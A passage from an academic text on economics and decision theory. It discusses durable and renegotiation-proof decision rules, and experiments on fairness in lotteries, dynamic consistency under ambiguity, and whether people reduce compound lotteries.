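When the types are 1a and 2b, both people would get 2 from A, but the rule chooses B, which gives them 1 each. Choosing B removes person 2's incentive to lie about her type. If the rule chose A there, a person of type 2a who claimed to be 2b would get A or B, worth 1.5 on average, while telling the truth would get her A or C, worth 1 on average. The rule is therefore incentive-efficient at every stage, although it is not classically efficient at any.

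Now suppose that, after both have learned their types, somebody proposes to choose A whatever the types are.

| Rule | Type 1a | Type 1b | Type 2a | Type 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Always A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Person 2 prefers the change whichever type she is, and so does person 1 if he is type 1a. The vote for A is therefore unanimous half the time. The existing rule still counts as efficient because an alternative must be at least as good for type 1b too, and that type would lose a great deal from the change.

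### What the vote reveals

Before the vote, person 2 does not know whether person 1 is of type 1a. If the proposal passes, she knows he is, since type 1b would never have voted for A. If it fails, she knows he is of type 1b, and the existing rule no longer works, because if she is of type 2a, she can now foresee that an honest report will lead to C, which is worth nothing to her. She reports 2b instead and gets B, worth 1. Person 1, who expected 6.5, ends up with 4.

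The rule was incentive compatible only while person 2 did not know person 1's type. Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, remarks that merely refusing to renegotiate can reveal such information. A person of type 1b would therefore prefer not to have a vote, even though he can veto the proposal.

Proposals also reveal information, because person 2 can ask who would want to suggest A. *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core* (Dutta and Vohra, 2001) uses this kind of inference in a theory of coalitions, where members can coordinate an objection to the existing arrangement using what they can credibly infer about one another.

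### Durable rules

Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it can withstand a vote to replace it. Under Legros's statement of the definition, a rule is durable if, for any alternative rule, the vote between the two has an equilibrium in which the existing rule wins with probability 1. An equilibrium here specifies how each type votes, what people would infer from a surprising result, and how they would then behave under either rule. Holmstrom and Myerson prove that there are rules that are both durable and efficient.

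Always choosing A is durable in their example, since person 2 gets the most she can and will veto everything else. But it lowers the two people's expected total from 5 to 3. Another rule does better, choosing A if person 1 is of type 1a, B if the types are 1b and 2b, and tossing a coin between A and C if they are 1b and 2a.

| Rule | Type 1a | Type 1b | Type 2a | Type 2b | Total, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
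| Existing rule | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Always A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Compromise | 2 | 4.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.625 |

Under the compromise, nobody gains by lying even if she knows the other person's type, so a vote cannot reveal anything that would make people start to lie. Provided that people tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying, each type can therefore secure what the compromise already gives it by voting no, and no type ends up worse off after a vote and whatever follows it. But the compromise is incentive-efficient at the interim stage, so no type can end up better off unless another ends up worse off. Nobody can therefore gain by calling a vote. The compromise gives up 0.375 of the expected total, and type 1b bears the whole loss.

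Legros thinks Holmstrom and Myerson's test is too easy to pass, and uses another of their examples to show why. Two people each have type a or b with equal probability. Decision A always gives both of them 2, and decision B gives both of them 3 if their types match and nothing if they differ. The existing rule always chooses A. The alternative asks for their types and chooses B if the reports match and A if they differ. If both report honestly, each has an expected payoff of 2.5.

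The existing rule is nonetheless durable. If each person expected the other to report a type at random under the alternative, honest reporting would be pointless, the alternative would be worth only 1.75, and both would vote against it. Holmstrom and Myerson accept this result because nobody can force people to communicate effectively.

Legros calls a rule strongly durable if no equilibrium of any such vote would give any type more than the rule does. He finds conditions under which efficient, strongly durable rules exist. He also objects that in Holmstrom and Myerson's account an outsider proposes the alternatives, whereas people who really govern themselves could make proposals and counterproposals. He acknowledges that his own theory, in which a mediator makes the proposals, is open to the same criticism.

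### Agreeing before anyone knows

The two people might avoid the problem by signing a contract before they learn their types. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, examines how the timing of commitment matters. He starts from the idea, associated with Ronald Coase, that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement. Some argue that this holds, within the limits set by incentives, if they agree on a rule before anyone has private information. If they bargain afterward, each offer or refusal may reveal some of that information, which can restrict what they can agree on.

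Crawford also shows that the restriction depends on how people bargain. Under at least one procedure for choosing a rule, people who already know their types can reach every incentive-efficient allocation they could have reached by committing beforehand.

An early contract works only if it holds even when both people want to cancel it. In Holmstrom and Myerson's example, two people who have contracted to follow the existing rule will both want to cancel if person 1 turns out to be of type 1a. McClennen's sophisticated chooser hired an agent who had to ignore one client's change of mind, whereas an enforcer here would have to hold two people to an agreement that neither still wants, for the sake of a type that person 1 turned out not to have.

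### Changing the result afterward

People may also renegotiate after they see the rule's result. *Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation* (Evans and Reiche, 2013) describes a standard test for this, which several economists have used in different versions. A rule passes if the parties would never vote unanimously to replace its result with one proposed by a neutral third party.

Holmstrom and Myerson's rule fails this test. If the reports are 1a and 2b, it chooses B, though both people would rather have A. If they are allowed to switch, someone of type 2a who expects the switch will claim to be 2b, just as she would have if the rule had chosen A in the first place. The compromise passes because, whatever it chooses, there is no alternative that both would prefer.

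Evans and Reiche study a different process, in which only one party can propose a change. For example, a firm's headquarters sets a schedule of quantities and prices, and a customer who knows how much he values the product chooses from it. The salesperson learns something about the customer from his order and can offer a new deal, but the customer can insist on the original one. If the order revealed exactly what the customer would pay, the salesperson would take all the remaining gains from trade. The customer foresees this, so he understates his interest.

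They show that many schedules survive anyway. The quantity must rise with the customer's valuation, though not too steeply, and no customer may get less than the salesperson would have sold him without a schedule. In equilibrium, customers order at random from the quantities meant for people who value the product no more than they do. The salesperson therefore learns from an order only the lowest valuation the customer might have, and her best response is to offer the same schedule again. The customer then buys what he would have bought if renegotiation had been impossible.

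### Designers who can commit only for a while

Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, consider a designer who deals with the same person repeatedly and can commit to the current period's rules but not to later ones. Columbia Business School's *How can economic mechanisms remain effective in a world of constant change?* gives taxpayers and customers as examples of such people. An institution that learns about them has a reason to change the rules it first announced.

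Economists usually simplify such problems by considering only rules under which people report their types truthfully. This works because the designer has promised not to use a report against the person who made it. Without that promise, a customer who admits that she would pay a high price this year will face a high price next year, so she has a reason to lie now.

Doval and Skreta solve this by letting the rule control how much the designer learns. The customer reports her type privately to a device, which then gives the designer only a probability that she is keen. Suppose half of all customers are keen. The device might announce "three quarters" for three in four keen customers and one in four lukewarm customers, and "one quarter" for the rest. Both probabilities are accurate and they average out to the true proportion, but the designer can't be certain from either one whether a particular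 customer is keen.

They prove that such devices can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium in which the designer offers a new mechanism each period. The designer then has to meet the usual conditions that people are willing to take part and to report honestly. He must also still want to carry on with his plan at each later stage, given what he has learned. A sophisticated chooser imposes this last condition on herself.

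In one application, a seller has two periods to sell a single durable good. An earlier analysis that allowed a narrower set of mechanisms concluded that the seller should post a price in each period. With the wider set, the seller can earn strictly more by rationing the good.

### Who can reopen the toss

The children cannot manipulate a coin toss, because it does not depend on anyone's report, and their mother learns nothing from the result about how much each child wants the treat. Her only reason to change the result would be her own ranking of the options. Once Abigail has won, she would be worse off with another toss, or any other division of the chances, than if she kept the treat, so she would veto any change that needed both children's consent. Wherever changes require unanimity, the result therefore stands, even if everyone judges the options afresh.

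If Benjamin could offer next week's treat in exchange, Abigail might accept, but by offering a trade he would concede that she had won this one. She also has this same power to refuse on the view that the winner owns the treat.

Unanimity also protects the plan that Gustafsson's ex ante prioritarian abandoned, in which a coin decided whether Alice or Bob would be better off. After heads, Alice will not agree to switch to the equal option, and after tails, Bob will not. The prioritarian could abandon the plan because she did not need their consent.

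The mother is in that position, since she can take the treat back from Abigail without asking. The salesperson in Evans and Reiche's model has less power, because the customer can insist on his original order. If Abigail could insist on keeping the treat, her mother could propose any number of new tosses without affecting the result.

Giving Abigail a vote, but no veto, would not be enough. Suppose the mother and both children decide by majority, and the mother judges her options afresh after each toss. Whenever one child won, the mother and the other child would vote to toss again, so the family would never reach a decision.

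A veto protects whatever arrangement is already in place, fair or not. If the mother had given Abigail the treat without a toss, Abigail could have blocked the first toss just as she can now block the second. A veto, like ownership, gives the mother no reason to toss the coin at all.

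## What people do once the coin has landed

A mother who needs nobody's consent can take the treat back from Abigail at any time, so whether the first toss stands depends on how she chooses. Experimenters have put people in her position and in Benjamin's. Each defense of the mother describes a way of choosing, and experiments can show how many people choose that way. They cannot show whether choosing that way is rational, since most people may be making the same mistake.

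### How common the mother's preference is

Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, paired people anonymously and let each set the probabilities of two outcomes. One outcome was better for the chooser and the other was better for her partner, so she could be fair only by giving up some of her chance of the outcome she preferred. Each person faced 28 such choices. Between 50 and 60 per cent of participants consistently tried to make the chances fairer.

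Most well-known alternatives to expected utility cannot explain this behaviour if they rank lotteries over final divisions of money. These include Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, the source of Carla's numbers.

The same participants also cared about results. In one task, both partners won or lost together on a coin toss, while in another, one partner won what the other lost. Each person faced the same risk in both tasks, but people chose the safe option over 50 per cent more often in the second task.

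A leading model combines the two concerns by averaging an ex ante score and an ex post score, as the mother could when comparing tosses for one treat and for two. Because the ex ante score depends only on expected payoffs, not on risk, the model implies that people who care more about equal chances also tolerate more risk. Feldman and López Vargas found no evidence that they do.

### Dividing tickets between two families

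Andreoni and colleagues asked 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego, to choose, both before and after a draw, how to divide lottery tickets between pairs of poor Kenyan families. Each task had 20 tickets, and the family holding the winning one received a $10 donation. A computer had already assigned ten tickets, and the participant assigned the other ten. Participants saw photographs of the families but did not know which was family A and which was family B, so they had no reason to favour either.

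Suppose the computer has given all ten of its tickets to family A. A participant who wants equal chances gives all ten of hers to family B. She then learns that one of her tickets has won, though not which one, and that she may reassign them. If she leaves them alone, family B wins. If she now gives five to each family, family A's overall chance is three in four, the same as that of a child whose mother grants him one extra toss. Under the geometric rule, using the children's utilities, her score falls from 0.6 to 0.566.

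In one version of the experiment, 71 people made their choices without knowing that they could revise them. They later revised 68.3 per cent of the choices they had a chance to change, and 71.1 per cent of these revisions led to an even split. Across this version and three others, which gave participants different experience beforehand, people first equalized the overall chances and then switched to an even split in 44.3 per cent of cases. They equalized the overall chances and then left their tickets alone, as Machina's mother or a resolute chooser would, in only 17.2 per cent.

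Most participants were not indifferent between their options. When Andreoni and colleagues offered to add 10 cents to the prize if a participant gave all her tickets to the family she had favoured less, participants refused in 75 per cent of cases. When the offer was $5, they still refused in 47 per cent of cases.

People could also split tickets evenly because they misjudge probabilities. Someone who gives a half chance more than half the weight of certainty will prefer to divide tickets, even if she doesn't care how well each family can expect to do. Andreoni and colleagues therefore ran another version with 61 people, in which a coin toss chose between two divisions of the $10 itself, one proposed by the computer and one by the participant. Someone who only misjudges probabilities would propose the same division before and after the toss.

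Participants nonetheless revised 42.6 per cent of their choices. The most common revision was to offset the computer's division beforehand and switch to equal shares afterward, but participants chose equal shares throughout just as often. Some people therefore seem to share the mother's concern with expected utilities, while others may only misjudge chances.

### A change of mind or the same rule twice

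These reversals suggest that Benjamin predicts people's behaviour well, but they do not show that people break their own plans. Andreoni and colleagues consider whether participants instead follow a simple rule of treating equal claimants equally in whatever choice is in front of them. To tell the explanations apart, they asked some participants to plan in advance and offered others a chance to give up the right to revise. The table shows what each kind of chooser would do if family A held all ten of the computer's tickets.

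| Chooser | First choice | After one of her tickets wins | Instructions given before the draw | Offer to rule out revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the mother's ranking afresh each time | All to B | Split evenly | All to B | Accepts, if she foresees her reversal |
| Keeps to the plan that was best at the start | All to B | All to B | All to B | Does not mind |
| Applies a rule of equal shares to each question | All to B | Split evenly | Split evenly | Refuses |

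In the planning version, 46 people first assigned their tickets and then, before learning anything about the draw, gave instructions for what to do if one of their own tickets won. Two thirds of their first choices equalized the overall chances, but only 16 per cent of their instructions did. Another 57 per cent of the instructions were for an even split. This fits the third row of the table.

A participant's tickets mattered only if one of them won, so her first choice was already an instruction for that case. People who changed it before the draw were answering the same question in two ways, depending on how the experimenters put it, rather than giving in to a temptation that arose later. Andreoni and colleagues leave open whether these participants overlooked the conflict or would have denied that the two questions were morally the same. In a survey afterward, none of those who had switched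 mentioned any tension, and one explained the revision as "Same as before".

The 72 people who were offered the chance to rule out revisions accepted in 40.6 per cent of cases, chose to keep the right to revise in 30.2 per cent and said they did not mind in the rest. The acceptances may not mean that many people foresaw their reversals and wanted to prevent them, because people were more likely to give up the right if they had seldom used it. Participants who had never revised in earlier rounds gave it up more than 65 per cent of the time, perhaps to save themselves the trouble of confirming their choices. Those who had twice switched from equal overall chances to an even split gave it up only 17 per cent of the time and chose to keep it more than half the time.

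Recursive preferences explain part of this pattern. Suppose the mother folds back. She considers what she will do if one of her tickets wins, finds that an even split scores 0.6 and giving everything to family B only 0.447, and plans the even split. When she thinks of the lottery as a single draw, she instead gives family B all her tickets. Her answers would then differ because she gives up reduction. But she would also accept the offer to rule out revisions, because this keeps the lottery a single draw, worth 0.6 to her. Most people who habitually revised refused that offer, so folding back does not describe them either.

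If voters behave like these participants, they may undo their own policies. Andreoni and colleagues give the example of health insurance. Voters might think it fair that everyone can buy insurance at a reasonable price while still healthy. When some people have fallen ill without it, the same voters may think it fair to make insurers cover them on ordinary terms. People who expect this have less reason to buy insurance while they are well. Epstein and Segal argue that a government should honour its lotteries to keep its credibility, and this argument seems stronger if most citizens would like it to toss the coin again.

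### When the loser has to accept the result

The families in Kenya had no say in the decisions, but Andreoni and colleagues mention one earlier experiment in which the people affected by the draw made them. Its 202 subjects played in pairs. A random draw determined which player was offered €9 and which was offered €1. If both accepted, they received those sums. Otherwise they got €2 each. If both players always accepted, each could expect €5.

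This is a harder test of the mother's answer to Benjamin than the random ultimatum game, in which a responder with a past chance lost no money by accepting a bad division. Here the loser had to give up €1 to honour the draw. Some players decided about both divisions before the draw, and others only after learning which one they had drawn. For some pairs the odds were even, and for others they depended on a deck of red and black cards in unknown proportions.

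| | Even odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the bad division before the draw | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| Accepted it after drawing it | 29.6% | 24.0% |
| Accepted it before the draw, drew it, and then withdrew | 5 of 9 | 5 of 12 |

The last row covers players who had accepted the bad division beforehand and then had a chance to reconsider. About half reopened the result. No player who had accepted the good division withdrew after drawing it, so only losers objected, as in the mother's family. Trautmann and Wakker had predicted this switch from judging the process before a draw to judging the outcome after it.

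The numbers are small. The equal division also paid the loser more, so the experiment cannot separate a concern for fairness from self-interest as a reason to withdraw. A player might also have rejected a bad division because she doubted that her partner would have accepted one. Even so, a quarter to 30 per cent of the players who decided only after drawing the bad division accepted it, as Machina's defense recommends, although this cost them money.

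### Which premise people give up when the odds are unknown

Under fairly weak further assumptions, people who dislike unknown odds cannot satisfy both dynamic consistency and dynamic separability, so an experiment can test which of the two they give up. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, ran such a test with 157 people in Rotterdam. "Consequentialism" in the title is the economists' name for separability.

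The experimenters used a bag of 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red, and the other 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The even-numbered cards had the same mix of colours. Each participant chose a colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and a colour to bet on if it was even, and won €10 if she was right.

Someone who dislikes unknown odds can bet on blue if the card's number is odd and yellow if it is even. This gives her exactly 67 winning cards out of 200, whatever the mix of blue and yellow, while betting on red in both cases gives her only 66. But her hedge depends on both branches, just as the mother's fair coin does. Once she learns that the card is odd, she is left with a bet on blue at unknown odds. She would now rather have red, which wins on 33 cards in 100.

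After the participants bet, the experimenters revealed whether the winning card's number was odd or even and let them choose again. Among the 51 people who disliked unknown odds, 47 per cent violated dynamic consistency and 26 per cent violated separability. These figures make people look more consistent than they were, because many had bet on red from the start and so had no hedge to abandon. Of the 22 people who disliked unknown odds and chose the hedge, 17 switched to red and only 4 kept to their plan. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that theories meant to describe behaviour should give up dynamic consistency.

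This result counts against Machina's rule as a description of how people handle unknown odds, since an agent who followed it would keep the hedge. It counts less against Hill's defense of cautious choosers, because the participants did not know, when they first chose, that they would hear anything about the card before the end. Hill could say that they had planned on hearing nothing, and that such a plan need not agree with what they do after hearing news. The experiment also cannot show whether they would have refused the news, or paid to avoid it, had they known it was coming.

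People who violated separability were not necessarily following Machina either. Those who were indifferent to unknown odds violated it 21 per cent of the time, almost as often as those who disliked unknown odds. *Are bygones bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2005) notes that psychological research on how feelings affect risk-taking also gives reason to doubt separability. A gambler who has just survived one risk may feel lucky and take another, without believing that the earlier risk gives her a reason to.

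### Naive, resolute and sophisticated subjects

Experimenters have also studied people who choose only for themselves. Many people prefer £30 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of £50, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of £50 to a 25 per cent chance of £30. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so these preferences violate independence. Economists call this the common ratio effect.

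Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, split the independence axiom into four principles about choices over time and tested each with real money. People violated "timing independence", which roughly requires someone to make the same choice whether she commits before a chance event or chooses after it. The resolute chooser and Machina's agent both satisfy this principle, since they later do what they would have committed to. The result is therefore evidence against both defenses as descriptions of the common ratio effect, though it does not show what people expected to do.

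To find that out, an experimenter needs to know how people value a decision tree as well as what they do in it. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, collected both kinds of evidence from 50 students at the University of York, who chose in 12 decision trees and bid for the right to play each one. Some of the trees resembled McClennen's side deal. At the start, the student could either take a slightly improved version of a 25 per cent chance of £30 or go on, with a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second choice between £30 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of £50.

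As with the side deal, a student with the common preferences goes on but then takes the £30 if she is naive, takes the improved lottery at once if she is sophisticated, and goes on and gambles if she is resolute. Her bid gives information that her choices do not. A naive student expects to gamble, so she bids as much as a resolute one. A sophisticated student bids only what the improved lottery is worth to her.

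Hey and Lotito found that most of the 50 students were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive ones, and that very few were sophisticated. They had to infer each student's type from all her choices and bids together because, even without decision trees, people asked the same question twice give different answers roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the time. The sample is too small to conclude much from the difference between the naive and the resolute, but the shortage of sophisticated choosers is harder to dismiss.

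Other tasks produce different behaviour. Georgalos (2016) had people divide money among investments with unknown odds, and classified most of those who were not indifferent to such odds as sophisticated, and few as naive or resolute. A person may look ahead when managing a portfolio but not when choosing among a few lotteries. If so, these experiments are unlikely to reveal one type of chooser that defenders of the mother could treat as normal.

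The evidence from the Kenyan lottery is closer to the mother's case. People in the lottery who habitually revised their choices knew from experience that they would do so again, but most of them declined to prevent it. A sophisticated mother would prevent the reversal. Few of these people would pay McClennen's entrepreneur a dollar to hold them to their plans.

### Whether people multiply the odds

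Carla's defense requires people to violate reduction, and Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested whether they do. He asked 142 people to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four ten-ball urns, and to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

1. The first urn held five red balls and five black ones.
2. The second held red and black balls in unknown proportions.
3. For the third, the experimenter drew a number from 0 to 10 to decide how many balls would be red.
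4. For the fourth, an even chance decided whether all the balls would be red or all of them black.

Someone who multiplies probabilities will see that the first, third and fourth urns all offer an even chance of winning, and will charge the same price for each. Only 23 people did so. Of these, 22 also charged the same price for the second urn as for the first, so they did not mind unknown odds. Of the 114 people who did mind, 113 violated reduction, meaning they did not charge the same price for the first, third and fourth urns.

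Some of the people who violated reduction valued the first and fourth urns equally and the third less. Carla would do this, because she dislikes receiving news in parts. A single draw settles everything in the first and fourth urns, but in the third she gets partial news when she learns how many balls are red. With a winning bet worth 1, she values the first and fourth urns at 0.333 and the third at about 0.310. Roughly as many people valued the first urn most and the fourth least. They minded the early draw itself, even when it settled everything, so Dillenberger's account of partial news does not explain their choices.

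A person passes Halevy's test only if her three prices match exactly, so anyone careless in naming prices would appear to violate reduction and would probably also appear to mind unknown odds. Such errors could make the two traits seem more closely related than they are. Later experiments have found a weaker connection. In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, most people who were neutral about unknown odds still failed to reduce compound lotteries, and almost a quarter of those who did reduce them were not neutral.

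*When Allais meets Ulysses* gave the same people several versions of the common ratio problem and found that the level of the probabilities also has an important effect on whether they violate reduction. According to *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), most students and policy makers reduce compound lotteries with known probabilities if the probabilities are simple enough. Those in the mother's case are among the simplest, since a second toss gives each child half of a half. If people reduce any compound lottery, they should reduce that one, so failing to reduce is unlikely to explain why someone would value the neighbour's toss more than her own.
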